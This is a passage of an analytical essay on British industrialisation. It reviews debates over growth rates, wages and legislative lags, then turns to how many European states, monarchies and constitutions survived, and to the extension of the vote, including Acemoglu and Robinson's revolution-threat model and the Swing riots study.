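| 12% of starting output | 12 + 88 = 100 | 240 + 176 = 416 | 2.9% |
| 6% of starting output | 6 + 94 = 100 | 120 + 188 = 308 | 2.3% |
| As in the row above, but at one-fifth of the old cotton price | 1.2 + 94 = 95.2 | 24 + 188 = 212 | 1.6% |

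The mills produce the same cloth in every row. The last row matters because cotton did become that much cheaper. Harley reports that by the late 1820s the relative price of a standard piece of calico was about a fifth of its level in the early 1780s. An economist can reasonably use either the old or the new prices, so no single growth rate is correct.

Much of the benefit of cheap cotton also went to foreign customers, which limited the gain to British incomes. Britain exported a lot of cotton, and competition between British firms pushed the price down. The price of British exports relative to imports fell by nearly half between 1800 and 1850. Machines could therefore transform an industry and the towns around it while national income rose only modestly.

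### Berg and Hudson's reply

Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson thought that Crafts was using the wrong evidence to judge the Industrial Revolution. In *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution* (1990; final version 1992), they argued that national accounts cannot rule out a fundamental change in how people live and work.

Some of their objections concern the data. Crafts's sample of industries left out metal wares, furniture, chemicals and engineering, among others. He also relied on estimates of how many people worked in each part of the economy, and their compiler had warned that the error for large groups could reach 60%. The estimates came mostly from burial records, which rarely gave occupations for women and children, though both were a growing part of the manufacturing workforce.

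Their other objection was that, even with perfect data, growth would be a poor guide to which industries were changing how they worked. The paper and wool industries grew slowly while installing machines, whereas coal mining grew at a respectable rate with little change in its manual methods. Berg and Hudson also noted that when Crafts compared seven European countries, he found a prolonged acceleration in industrial output only in Britain and Hungary. Germany and Russia showed none, though both plainly changed a great deal as they industrialised, so his method can easily miss a transformation.

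They pointed instead to new technology and ways of organising work, the use of women's and children's labour, regional specialisation and population growth. People at the time noticed the change. In 1806 the writer Patrick Colquhoun said that the progress of manufactures over the previous thirty years "exceeds all credibility". In 1820 Robert Owen, who had run a large cotton mill, described an enormous increase in productive power but complained that workers could no longer afford the comforts their labour had once bought. Although he was describing a revolution in production, his complaint fits the gradualists' income figures quite well.

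In 1992, Crafts and Harley conceded that British growth between 1750 and 1850 was remarkable by international standards and that industrial change had helped alter the social structure. But they still denied that growth "leapt spectacularly in one generation" because of new inventions in manufacturing.

The argument then turned to whether innovation had spread beyond cotton and iron. The economist Peter Temin pointed out that Britain also exported paper, soap and woollen goods, which suggested that those industries were improving too. Harley and Crafts (2000), in *Simulating the two views of the industrial revolution*, answered with a model in which such exports rose without any improvement in productivity, because a growing population had to pay for imported food.

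Pereira tested individual industries for a change in their growth trend between 1750 and 1800. He found one in nearly all of them, usually in the last quarter of the century. Annual growth rose from 1.2% to 2.4% in linen and from 0.6% to 1.6% in woollen cloth. The acceleration was therefore broader than Crafts and Harley had claimed, but it was fairly small outside a few industries.

Berg and Hudson's point about averages matters more for institutions than the exact growth rate does, because slow national growth doesn't show that every community or trade had time to adapt. By the usual estimates, the number of cotton handloom weavers in Britain fell from about 240,000 in 1830 to about 43,000 in 1850, an abrupt change for people in that trade.

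### The shift out of farming

If Britain was already fairly rich in 1750, it must have changed a lot before the factories. The University of Cambridge's Economies Past project estimated men's occupations in England and Wales, using wills and inventories of the possessions people left at death for the years before 1800. Farmers were about twenty times as likely as labourers to leave these documents, so the researchers used baptism registers, which covered all social groups, to correct the totals.

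Shaw-Taylor (2024) reports in *How important was agriculture before and during the Industrial Revolution?* that 64% of men worked in farming in 1601, 47% in 1701, 43% in 1761 and 28% in 1851. More than half of this fall came before the Cromford mill opened in 1771. The share then barely moved for about fifty years, and fell again in the second quarter of the nineteenth century.

Shaw-Taylor (2025), in *When did England and Wales industrialise?*, reports that the share of men in manufacturing and building rose from 30% in 1601 to 43% in 1701, then stayed almost flat until 1900. He calls the earlier rise "labour-intensive industrialisation", although these men worked by hand and production was not mechanised. Most Englishmen had therefore left farming before there were any cotton mills, and they did so under much the same crown, Parliament and Church.

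The same records also support Berg and Hudson. During the eighteenth century, many southern and eastern counties lost industry as textile work moved to the northern coalfields, but the national average shows almost none of this. The estimates also leave out women, who did most of the hand spinning that the first machines replaced.

Crafts later used the new occupational figures to revise his own work in *Productivity Growth during the British Industrial Revolution*. If so many men already worked in industry in the mid-eighteenth century, fewer joined it afterwards, so more of the growth in industrial output must have come from higher output per worker. He therefore concluded that industrial productivity grew faster than historians believed in the 1980s, though still more slowly than earlier writers had claimed.

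A different method puts the start of growth even earlier. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated English productivity from wages and population. In its simplest form their model is

w = φ + a − αl

where w, a and l are the logarithms of real wages, productivity and the number of workers, and φ is a constant. Land is fixed, so extra workers push wages down, and α measures how strongly. The Black Death provides an estimate of α because plague cut the population for reasons unrelated to wages. Any rise in wages that the number of workers can't explain then counts as productivity.

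England's population and wages were almost the same in 1630 as in 1300, so productivity had apparently not improved in between. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity began to grow in 1600, at about 2% a decade until 1800, then 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860.

The early start is better supported than the small size of the later acceleration. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated the date of the first change from the data, but fixed the second at 1810 in advance. The abstract of an earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), gave 4% a decade for the first phase, so the estimate has changed a lot. The result also depends on how they treat land. Coal replaced firewood and animal power, which both need a lot of land, and coal use in England and Wales rose about twentyfold between 1700 and 1850. They count land's falling importance separately from productivity,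 and find a much larger jump in 1810 when they don't allow for it. The switch to fossil fuel is a large part of what most people mean by the Industrial Revolution, so a small rise in productivity on this definition doesn't show that little changed.

### Engels' pause

Workers' pay could lag far behind rising output per worker. In 2009 the economic historian Robert Allen named this gap "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who had described the poverty of English factory workers in 1845. By Allen's figures, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

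Allen argued that the new technology raised the demand for capital and that profits took a larger share of national income. Owners reinvested those profits, and once they had built up enough capital, wages began to rise with output.

This account depends partly on which wage series one uses. Allen used Charles Feinstein's, which shows little improvement until the 1840s. Gregory Clark's series for unskilled building workers is flat in the eighteenth century but rises sharply after 1800, which would end the pause decades earlier.

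Crafts (2020) argued in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* that labour's share of national income had changed little. ITIF (2020), an American think tank, reports that in his figures wages rose 12% and output per worker rose 16% between 1770 and 1820. That gap is much smaller than Allen's, though it covers a different period. Crafts distinguishes what a wage can buy from what it costs the employer relative to the price of the product. If bread becomes more expensive while cloth becomes cheaper, a weaver's wage can keep pace with the value of his cloth and still buy little more food.

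Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the slow rise in wages to rapid population growth. Crafts suggests that slow wage growth may have been a good outcome, since such a large rise in population might have made workers poorer instead. If Allen is right that the gains went to profits, unions and factory laws might have won workers a larger share. If population growth held wages down, those laws could still have made work safer and hours shorter, but they would have raised pay less.

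### How long Parliament took

Vickers and Ziebarth (2019), in *Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change*, argue that inventions take decades to affect a whole economy because people must first make other investments and change property rights. Crafts estimated that steam added about 0.01 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1760 and 1800, compared with about 0.4 points after 1850. When machines put people out of work, the first help often came from the Poor Law, which was about two centuries old and originally meant to help people through bad harvests.

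Parliament's new laws came later. The table gives the lag from three starting points: Cromford; 1785, when mechanised spinning was spreading quickly; and 1800, after which steam power and iron output grew fast.

| Law | Year | Years after 1771 | Years after 1785 | Years after 1800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal of the ban on unions | 1824 | 53 | 39 | 24 |
| Factory Act | 1833 | 62 | 48 | 33 |
| Limited Liability Act | 1855 | 84 | 70 | 55 |
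| Elementary Education Act | 1870 | 99 | 85 | 70 |

The repeal of the Combination Acts in 1824 let workers combine to bargain over wages, although Parliament restricted strikes again the next year and gave unions secure legal status only in 1871. The Factory Act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills, limited older children's hours and created four paid inspectors to enforce this. The Limited Liability Act of 1855 let ordinary companies limit what their shareholders could lose if the business failed. The Education Act of 1870 set up elected boards to build schools where the churches had not provided enough places.

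None of these changes came within a generation of Cromford in 1771, and the average lag is about 75 years. If we count from 1800 instead, the repeal of the union ban took only 24 years, which would count as an abrupt break, and the Factory Act came slightly too late to count as one. There is a case for the later date, because Parliament had little reason in 1771 to legislate for a handful of mills.

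The lags also depend on which law counts as the response. Parliament banned unions in 1799 and 1800, less than thirty years after Cromford, although it did so in large part because it feared a revolution like the one in France. In 1802 it passed a law to protect apprentices in cotton mills, but the law relied on unpaid local visitors and many owners ignored it. Parliament reacted to the factories within about a generation, but took twice as long to pass a law with effective enforcement.

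Slow economic change cannot explain the whole delay either. Rivalry between the Church of England and Dissenters held up state schooling for decades, and the extension of the vote in 1867 made schooling more urgent. Most early cotton mill owners worked in partnerships and managed without limited liability. It mattered more to later businesses that needed far more capital, such as railways, whose promoters obtained it through separate Acts of Parliament long before ordinary firms could get it by registering. The general law took 25 years rather than 84 if the count starts from the opening of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway in 1830.

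## How many states survived

Europe had about 500 independent political units in 1500 and about 25 four centuries later, according to the American sociologist Charles Tilly, whose figures First Things' *State-formation* repeats. Tilly's period starts more than 250 years before the first cotton machines, and most of the states that vanished did so before Europe had many factories, so the 5% survival rate these figures imply does not measure how many states survived industrialization.

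The starting figure is also uncertain. *War Did Make States* (Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues, 2023) gives Tilly's estimate as 200 units in 1500 and as few as 25 in 1918. Stuurman's *Millennium of European State Formation* reports a fall from over 1,000 in about the year 1000 to about 30 in the twentieth century. Historians agree on the late totals but not the early ones, because medieval Europe was full of bishoprics, free cities and lordships that were independent in only some respects.

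### When Europe's states disappeared

The political scientist Scott Abramson compiled data that help date the losses. He counted a territory as a state if it could tax, had a common executive and was free of foreign occupation, and he included members of the Holy Roman Empire that acted as if they were independent. Cederman and colleagues report that, by this definition, Europe had 263 states in 1490 and 215 in 1790. By 1815 roughly 60 remained: 39 in Germany (including Austria and Prussia), about eight in Italy and about a dozen elsewhere.

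| Period | States at the start | States at the end | Share of the whole fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1490–1790 | 263 | 215 | 20% |
| 1790–1815 | 215 | about 60 | 65% |
| 1815–1900 | about 60 | about 25 | 15% |

The shares are rough because the figures combine different definitions, but the middle row has by far the largest share under any reasonable definition. In 1803, under French pressure, the Holy Roman Empire abolished nearly all of its church-ruled territories and left only six free cities. Italian and German unification, in the last row, together ended about 40 states, though new countries such as Belgium, Greece and Romania make the net loss smaller.

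Cederman and colleagues also measured territorial concentration, which takes the size of states into account. They squared each state's share of Europe's land and added up the squares, which gives the chance that two places picked at random lie in the same state. This figure rose from 0.09 in 1490 to 0.23 in 1790, jumped during the Napoleonic wars and stayed above 0.3 for the rest of the nineteenth century. By this measure, probably more than half of the consolidation came before 1790.

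### State deaths since 1816

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal made the first systematic study of why states die. She defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. Becoming a protectorate therefore counts as state death, even if the country keeps its king and courts, but a revolution does not.

Her list of states is a revised version of the standard register, the Correlates of War Project's *State System Membership (v2024)*. To be listed in that register for the years before 1920, a state must have had a population of at least 500,000 and hosted diplomats from both Britain and France at the rank of chargé d'affaires or higher.

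Fazal wrote in *The Return of Conquest?* that a state disappeared every three years, on average, between 1816 and 1945, or about 43 in all. About a quarter of the states that existed in that period died violently. The world then had about a third as many states as now, or roughly 65, so each had about a 0.5% chance of disappearing in a given year. At that rate, just over half of the states of 1816 would have lasted until 1945. This fits the finding in Fazal's *State Death* that about half of the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist.

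The rate then fell sharply. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, found that conquest and occupation almost never ended states after 1945.

The standard register, however, leaves out most of the world. For 1820 it lists 23 states, all in Europe and the Americas. Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths built an alternative, the International System(s) Dataset, whose first version included only states with at least 100,000 people. *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816--2011* (Griffiths and Butcher, 2013) counted 134 states in 1816 and found that the number was lowest in 1912.

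For the second version of the dataset, Butcher and Griffiths lowered the threshold to 10,000 people (*Codebook International System(s) Dataset (ISD), Version 2*, 2020). A state must also have autonomy over a specific population, and its sovereignty must be either uncontested or acknowledged by the relevant international actors. The lower threshold and further research raised the total for the two centuries from 363 states to 482. According to *Before Colonization*, a review of their latest book in Asian Review of Books, they now count about 219 states in 1820, and their count converges with the standard one only around the First World War.

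The standard register had about 45 members by 1914. If the two counts were close, at most about a quarter of the 219 states of 1820 could have kept their independence until then. The true share must be lower, because some of the states of 1914 were new.

The second version lists end dates for its 120 new entries, most of them small states. Twelve are German states that ended in 1866, when Prussia defeated Austria and formed a federation in northern Germany. Another 56, all outside Europe, ended between 1880 and 1914. The two groups lost very different things. The duchy of Brunswick gave up control of its foreign policy but kept its own government inside Germany. In Benin, British troops burned the capital in 1897 and sent the king into exile.

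Even this list omits most African polities. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Africa as a Success Story* (2026) reports an estimate of about 45,000 polities in Africa in 1880. At most 900 of them (2%) had a state-like structure, though these held roughly 44% of the population. Most Africans lived in the others, which no register of states would include, and colonial governments ended the independence of nearly all of them within about thirty years.

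### The larger European states of 1760

The forward count below covers every European state that had at least a million subjects in Europe in 1760 and ran its own foreign policy. Population figures for the period are rough, and Tuscany falls just short of a million. The list omits the Holy Roman Empire because it includes the empire's larger members separately.

A state counts as surviving if no other state has annexed it or merged with it on the other's terms, even if its name or government has changed. Wartime occupation alone does not count as the end of a state. "Absorbed" includes states that joined a new federation or broke up, and "refounded" means a state formally lost its independence and later recovered it.

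| State in 1760 | In 1914 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | Surviving | Surviving |
| France | Surviving | Surviving |
| Spain | Surviving | Surviving |
| Portugal | Surviving | Surviving |
| Sweden | Surviving | Surviving |
| Denmark–Norway | Surviving, as Denmark | Surviving |
| Swiss Confederacy | Surviving | Surviving |
| Russia | Surviving | Surviving |
| Savoy–Sardinia | Surviving, as Italy | Surviving, as Italy |
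| Dutch Republic | Refounded, 1813 | Refounded |
| Habsburg monarchy | Surviving | Absorbed: broke up, 1918 |
| Ottoman Empire | Surviving | Absorbed: broke up, 1922 |
| Poland–Lithuania | Absorbed, 1795 | Refounded, 1918 |
| Papal States | Absorbed, 1870 | Refounded, 1929, as Vatican City |
| Venice | Absorbed, 1797 | Absorbed |
| Naples and Sicily | Absorbed, 1860–61 | Absorbed |
| Prussia | Absorbed into Germany, 1867–71 | Absorbed |
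| Saxony | Absorbed into Germany, 1867–71 | Absorbed |
| Bavaria | Absorbed into Germany, 1871 | Absorbed |

Of the 19 states, 11 (58%) survived to 1914 and nine (47%) survive today. If refounded states are counted, the total is 12 (63%) at both dates, but they are not the same 12, because after the First World War two empires broke up, Poland was re-established and the pope regained a state of about half a square kilometre.

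Several marks are open to dispute. Prussia dominated the Germany that absorbed it, and the Correlates of War register treats the two as a single state, as it does the Ottoman Empire and Turkey. Following the register in both cases raises the number of survivors today from nine to 11.

France has existed continuously as a country since 1760, but it has had three kinds of monarchy and five republics. If each new regime counts as a new state, France drops out and today's forward count falls from nine to eight, or 42%. Applied consistently, that rule would also remove Spain, Portugal, Sweden, Switzerland, Russia and Italy, where revolutions, coups or civil wars overturned governments. Only Britain and Denmark, or 11%, would then have a good claim to have lasted.

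### Whether such losses were normal

States with at least a million people were much safer between 1606 and 1760 than in the equally long period from 1760 to 1914, when eight out of 19 lost their independence at least temporarily. France, Spain, England, Russia, Venice, Poland–Lithuania and the other states of that size in 1606 all still existed in 1760. The closest to an exception was Scotland, which had perhaps a million people and merged with England in 1707.

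Europe's total number of states also fell slowly, by about 18% in the three centuries after 1490. That is a net figure that includes new states, so more states may have ended than it shows. Cederman and colleagues found that, up to 1790, large states were more likely overall to end than small ones. Small states ended more often in wartime and large ones in peacetime, when royal marriages and inheritance could merge two kingdoms. Several of the biggest mergers, such as that of Poland and Lithuania in 1569, happened before 1606, so the calm after that year was a little less typical of the early modern period than it looks.

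A state's age might also affect its chances of survival. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer and colleagues (2023) used statistical methods from medical survival studies to analyse how long hundreds of premodern states lasted. The risk that a state would end rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off. They suggest that states may become less resilient through environmental damage, growing inequality, increasing complexity or elites who take too much, but they did not test which of these was responsible.

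Their result means we shouldn't assume that an old state is safe. Most of the large states of 1760 were more than two centuries old, so their risk should have been high even without industrialisation. But France, England and Venice were already more than two centuries old in 1606, and they survived the next 154 years. Ageing alone therefore can't explain why the losses came after 1760.

### Today's members of the United Nations

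The United Nations has 193 members, and about 18 have been independent without a formal break since before 1760. A dozen are European, including the nine survivors in the table and very small states such as San Marino. The others are China, Japan, Iran, Thailand, Nepal and Oman, all in Asia. Counting backward from today's members therefore gives a survival rate of about 9%, compared with 47% when counting forward from the larger European states.

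The share is low mainly because there are so many new states. *The Long Run Trend in Sovereign State Proliferation* (Papanikos, 2026) counts 36 sovereign states in 1820 and 195 in 2020, with the fastest growth during decolonisation. If the world still had about 65 states, those 18 would make up more than a quarter of them.

Some of the new members are old countries that colonial powers had taken over, such as Korea, Cambodia and Morocco. Including such cases roughly doubles the backward count. But most colonies became independent within borders that Europeans had drawn, so the older states inside those borders did not return. Butcher and Griffiths' list includes Ibadan, Egba, Ijebu and Benin, all now part of Nigeria.

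The trend reversed in Europe too. Territorial concentration fell after the multiethnic empires collapsed at the end of the First World War. It stood at 0.17 after the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up. Cederman and colleagues say Europe had last been so fragmented in the early seventeenth century. They suggest that the reasons may include nationalism, which they think has mostly divided states, and new norms against conquest.

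### What industry had to do with it

Three of the eight large European states that lost their independence before 1914 fell without the help of industrial technology. Russia, Prussia and Austria finished dividing Poland–Lithuania in 1795, and Napoleon Bonaparte ended the Venetian republic in 1797 and annexed the Netherlands in 1810. Industrial technology could still plausibly end states by helping some of them absorb others. Railways let a government move an army in days, steamships could carry troops up rivers, and rifles and machine guns let a small force defeat a large one.

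The other five states lost their independence between 1860 and 1871, and Germany is the best European case for technology as a cause. In the war of 1866, Prussia sent its troops to the front on five railway lines, while Austria relied mainly on one. Prussian infantry also had breech-loading rifles, which fired several times as fast as the Austrians' muzzle-loaders. Mechanised production had reached Germany by about 1840, so most German states lost their independence within about 30 years of its arrival, just short enough to count as an abrupt break.

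Prussia had been growing by conquest for two centuries before it had railways. Cederman and colleagues found that between 1490 and 1790 large states gained most from wars, and that states which had already gained territory by war tended to gain more. The link between war and expansion was still very strong from 1790 to 1915. Industry may have sped up a process already under way.

Naples fits the technological explanation less well. Its government had opened Italy's first railway in 1839, but it still fell after Giuseppe Garibaldi landed in Sicily in 1860 with about a thousand volunteers, many of them carrying old muskets. Garibaldi arrived on two steamships and later entered the city of Naples by train, but he won largely because Sicilians revolted and the king's officials and soldiers stopped obeying orders.

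The evidence for industrial conquest is stronger outside Europe. The 1897 expedition against Benin brought Maxim guns, an early machine gun, and took the capital in under two weeks. The end dates in Butcher and Griffiths' codebook allow a rough test across many cases. Of the 120 new entries, 25 ended from 1816 to 1840, or about one a year, before steamships and modern rifles had much effect on colonial wars. Another 56 ended from 1880 to 1914, or 1.6 a year, even though fewer states were left to conquer.

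The earlier losses need an explanation other than industrialization. Jaisalmer, in north-western India, came under the East India Company's control in 1818, when the Company's soldiers fought with muskets. Siam ended the kingdom of Vientiane in 1827. Europeans could conquer without factories, but they conquered faster and further inland once they had them.

Transport also affected what conquerors could do with the land. Butcher (2025), in *Before Colonization*, argues that most non-Western states of the nineteenth century ruled through vassals because moving people, goods and ideas was so hard. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* adds that competition between states pushed rulers towards direct taxation only where transport and communication were already good. A king who depends on vassals can lose them one by one to a stronger neighbour. Railways and telegraphs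 made transport and communication much easier for governments that could afford them.

The same technology helped other, stronger states survive, and it could also help them take over their neighbours. Ethiopia had little industry, but its emperor Menelik II bought rifles abroad and defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. His forces also absorbed smaller neighbours, including the kingdom of Gomma. Japan industrialised, avoided colonisation and annexed Korea in 1910.

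Fazal's statistics count against the idea that industrial strength decided which states survived. She found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die, while the link between a state's power and its survival was tenuous. Lemke's *How States Die* uses a much broader definition of a state and finds no relationship between strength and death. Gleditsch explains that Lemke's data include groups that controlled territory without foreign recognition, so the result does not depend on counting only well-connected European states. But powerful states also have more chances to fight and lose major wars, so machine guns could still have been decisive at Benin even if the average link is weak.

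State deaths and conquest became rarer after 1945 even though weapons became far more destructive, which is a further problem for a purely technological account. Fazal credits an international norm against conquest, which the United States promoted and enforced. The political scientist Dan Altman is more sceptical about how much the norm achieved. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), his work shows that large conquests have waned since 1945 but governments have continued to seize small pieces of territory. In *Conquest Is Back* (2025), an extract on RealClearWorld, Fazal warns that the norm is crumbling and that other powers may be tempted to copy Russia if it keeps parts of Ukraine. If she is right, the death rate has been low since 1945 more because powerful governments showed restraint than because states became sturdier.

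## Monarchy, the vote and constitutions

Eight of the nine large European states that have lasted since 1760 were monarchies in that year. France, Portugal, Russia and Italy are now republics. Britain, Spain, Sweden and Denmark still have monarchs, though Spain had none from 1931 to 1975, and none of the four monarchs governs. Because these states outlasted their old political systems, the survival of states and the survival of political systems need to be counted separately.

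### Monarchs who govern and monarchs who only reign

In *Why Monarchy?* (2021), Gerring, Wig and colleagues traced monarchy in Europe back to 1100 and elsewhere back to 1700. They count a state as a monarchy only if one person holds a hereditary office for life and has more political influence than anyone else in the country, so Britain and Sweden no longer qualify.

By this definition, Europe had roughly sixty monarchies and a handful of republics in the High Middle Ages, so about nine states in ten had a hereditary ruler. The number of European monarchies began to fall in the fifteenth century and dropped steeply in the eighteenth, partly because states merged. The number of monarchies worldwide stayed fairly constant in the nineteenth century until 1870, then declined slowly. Republics outnumbered monarchies for the first time in 1910. About 13 monarchies remain, or roughly 7% of the world's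 states.

Guillen (2018) counted 43 monarchies at the end of 2016, including Commonwealth countries that share Britain's monarch. About thirty of them have a king or queen who doesn't rule.

The decline of monarchy after 1870 roughly coincides with the spread of industry, but Gerring and his co-authors found no link between a country's income per head and the fall of its monarchy. The surviving monarchies tend to be richer than the republics around them. Gerring and his co-authors explain the decline by changes in communication. In a large country of illiterate villagers who spoke many languages, people needed an obvious person to obey, and a king's eldest son was easier to agree on than the ablest general. Newspapers, postal services and radio later let politicians address a whole population at once, which made other ways of choosing a ruler practical.

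The study tested this with data on radios. A doubling of radios in a country was associated with a fall of about two percentage points in the chance that it was a monarchy fifteen years later. The link held even without the states that the First World War had defeated or badly weakened. But regular broadcasting began only around 1920, so radio can't explain why republics had already overtaken monarchies by 1910. Newspapers and telegraphs might explain it, but the study did not test them.

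Another of their results fits the survival reading better. Between 1800 and 1920, the odds that a monarchy's system of government would break down in a given year were about 40% lower than for other regimes, after allowing for income, population and region. Between 1920 and 2006, they were about 50% higher. Monarchy was the more stable form of government for most of the first century of industrialisation, so an observer in 1900 had some reason to expect it to last.

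### Democracies and written constitutions

Many countries went from monarchy to dictatorship, so the spread of democracy has to be measured separately. The political scientists Carles Boix, Michael Miller and Sebastian Rosato built a dataset on democracy that starts in 1800. They count a country as democratic if voters choose its government in free elections and at least half of its men can vote.

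In *The Third Wave* (1991), Samuel Huntington counted 45% of countries with over a million people as democracies in 1922, 20% in 1942, 32% in 1962, 25% in 1973 and 45% in 1990. His definition differs somewhat from Boix's, but not by enough to explain the rise from Boix's figure of about a fifth in 1914 to 45% in 1922. The fall between 1922 and 1942 counts against the idea that industry steadily produces democracy, because most of the countries that lost democratic government in those years were becoming more industrial.

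Written constitutions have changed even more often. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* that only half last more than 19 years. Their earlier paper, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, gives a mean lifespan of 17 years since 1789. The figures probably treat constitutions still in force differently.

If the risk were the same every year, a typical life of 19 years would mean that about 3.6% of constitutions ended annually, roughly seven times the rate at which states disappeared between 1816 and 1945. In practice, the risk is higher for new constitutions. "There is a lot of infant mortality", Ginsburg told the University of Illinois. The university reports a typical life of 32 years in western Europe but about 10 in Africa.

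We can't tell from these numbers whether industrialisation made constitutions last less long, because there were hardly any written national constitutions before 1787 to compare them with. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) found that wars and other crises destabilise constitutions, which suggests that much of the risk comes from events with no direct link to industrialisation. A new constitution may also change little, since a country can replace the text and keep the same parliament, courts and ruling party. Even when the text stays the same, a general may ignore it.

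### Parliament and its voters

Britain has no single written constitution to replace, and no revolutionary government refounded its Parliament during the industrial period. Parliament instead changed who could vote.

Before 1832 the rules for electing the House of Commons had barely changed in nearly two hundred years. Most of the large industrial towns had no MPs of their own. Dunwich, a port on the Suffolk coast, had two, although most of it had fallen into the sea. About 232 people lived there in 1831, and around 33 men could vote.

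The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the share of Britons aged 20 or over who could vote in *On Democracy* (1998).

| Reform | Main groups that gained the vote | Share of adults with the vote afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1832 | | 4.4% |
| 1832 Act | Middle-class householders in towns, better-off tenants in the countryside | 7.1% |
| 1867 Act | Many working-class men in towns | 16.4% |
| 1884 Act | Many working-class men in the countryside | 28.5% |
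| 1918 Act | Nearly all other men, most women over 30 | 74% |
| 1928 Act | Women on the same terms as men | 97% |

Estimates for 1832 are somewhat higher for England alone. Only men could vote in 1884, so 28.5% of adults means nearly 60% of men. Britain therefore first passes Boix, Miller and Rosato's test after the third reform, more than a century after the Cromford mill opened.

The shares also overstate how free the early voters were. They voted in public until the Ballot Act of 1872, so a landlord could see how his tenants voted. An elected majority also counted for more by 1928 than in 1831, because in 1911 the House of Lords had lost its power to block most laws permanently.

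Parliament had the same name and legal identity in 1931 as in 1831, and bills still went through three readings in the Commons and then to the Lords and the king. But more than nine in ten of the people who could elect it belonged to groups that had no vote a century earlier. No single reform before 1918 gave the vote to more than about one adult in eight. An observer checking every thirty years would have found a familiar parliament with a rather larger electorate each time.

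### Why the rich might give up their monopoly

It is not obvious why MPs whom a wealthy minority had elected would give votes to people likely to tax that minority. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argued that they did it to prevent revolution. Their argument has five steps:

- The poor have no vote but can sometimes revolt. Usually they are too disorganised, but occasionally a slump or a lost war gives them a chance.
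- When that happens, the rich can offer them money.
- The poor know that the rich will stop paying once the danger has passed, because the rich still control the government.
- If dangerous years are rare, the offer is worth little and the poor would do better to revolt.
- The rich therefore extend the vote, which lets the poor tax them in quiet years as well.

To illustrate the choice with invented numbers, suppose there are four poor people for every rich one. Without transfers, a poor person earns 10 a year and a rich person 100. Taking 20 from each rich person would give each poor person another 5, for a total of 15. A revolution would destroy much of the country's wealth but leave each poor person with 13 a year and the rich with nothing.

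| What happens | Average income of a poor person | Average income of a rich person |
|---|---|---|
| No transfers | 10 | 100 |
| Transfers only in dangerous years, one year in five | 11 | 96 |
| Transfers only in dangerous years, four years in five | 14 | 84 |
| The poor get the vote and transfers every year | 15 | 80 |
| Revolution | 13 | 0 |

If one year in five is dangerous, the poor expect 11 from the elite's offer and 13 from revolution, so they revolt unless they get the vote. The rich prefer 80 to nothing and extend it. They would happily promise transfers every year to avoid this, but nobody would believe them. If four years in five are dangerous, the rich will have to keep paying anyway. The poor expect 14, which is better than revolution, and the rich keep both their power and an average of 84. (Acemoglu and Robinson also allow for people who value money now over money later, which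 moves the threshold but not the logic.)

Acemoglu and Robinson's theory implies that a well-organised working class might be less likely to win control of the government. They use this to explain why imperial Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, introduced a welfare state before it had democratic government. The theory depends on the poor being able to threaten the rich, so some forecasters fear that automation could reverse democratisation.

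In the theory, industrialisation increases the threat of revolution by raising inequality and drawing people into cities. When the rich have more, the poor stand to gain more from a revolution, and crowded towns make it easier to organise one. By the estimates Acemoglu and Robinson use, inequality in England and Wales rose a great deal between 1823 and 1871 and then fell. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, which fits the theory, but other changes over those sixty years could have raised them too, and the later figure partly reflects the cost of the First World War. *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, by Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, later found that democracy does not uniformly reduce inequality, which weakens the assumption that the poor reliably use the vote to tax the rich.

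The theory also assumes that the vote is hard to take back. France's government gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848 and took it away from 2.8 million of them in 1850. A year later, Louis Napoleon seized power in a coup. If a parliament can take away the vote almost as easily as it can cancel welfare payments, giving people the vote doesn't solve the problem of trust.

### What moved the voters and MPs of 1831

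Earl Grey, the prime minister whose government passed the first Reform Act, told the House of Lords that he was "reforming to preserve, and not to overthrow". That fits the theory, but a politician who wanted reform for other reasons might well have said the same to reassure the nervous landowners there.

*Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) tests whether the threat of revolution increased support for democratic reform. In the Swing riots, between August 1830 and the spring of 1831, farm labourers across much of England rioted over low pay and the threshing machines that took away their winter work. England held one general election before the riots peaked and another in April–June 1831, when reform was the main issue. Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots, counted those within 10 km of each of England's 244 constituencies, and compared the counts with the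 share of seats won by the Whigs and Radicals, who supported reform.

Each additional riot nearby raised the reformers' share of a constituency's seats by 0.47 percentage points. By this estimate, the riots raised the reformers' average share from 42.9% to 48.1%. The actual share rose to 56.6%, so the estimate attributes about two-fifths of the rise to the riots, though Aidt and Franck call it about half. Riots more than 50 km away made no clear difference.

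The number of riots in a constituency did not predict how it had voted in 1830, before most of them happened. This makes it less likely that the riots broke out in places that were already turning against the Tories. Aidt and Franck also used the walking time from Sevenoaks in Kent, where the riots began, to predict how many riots a constituency would have. The riots had spread along the roads, and distance from Sevenoaks should not otherwise have affected the vote. This method gave a larger estimate of the riots' effect, though it would mislead if other influences on the election had also spread from the south-east.

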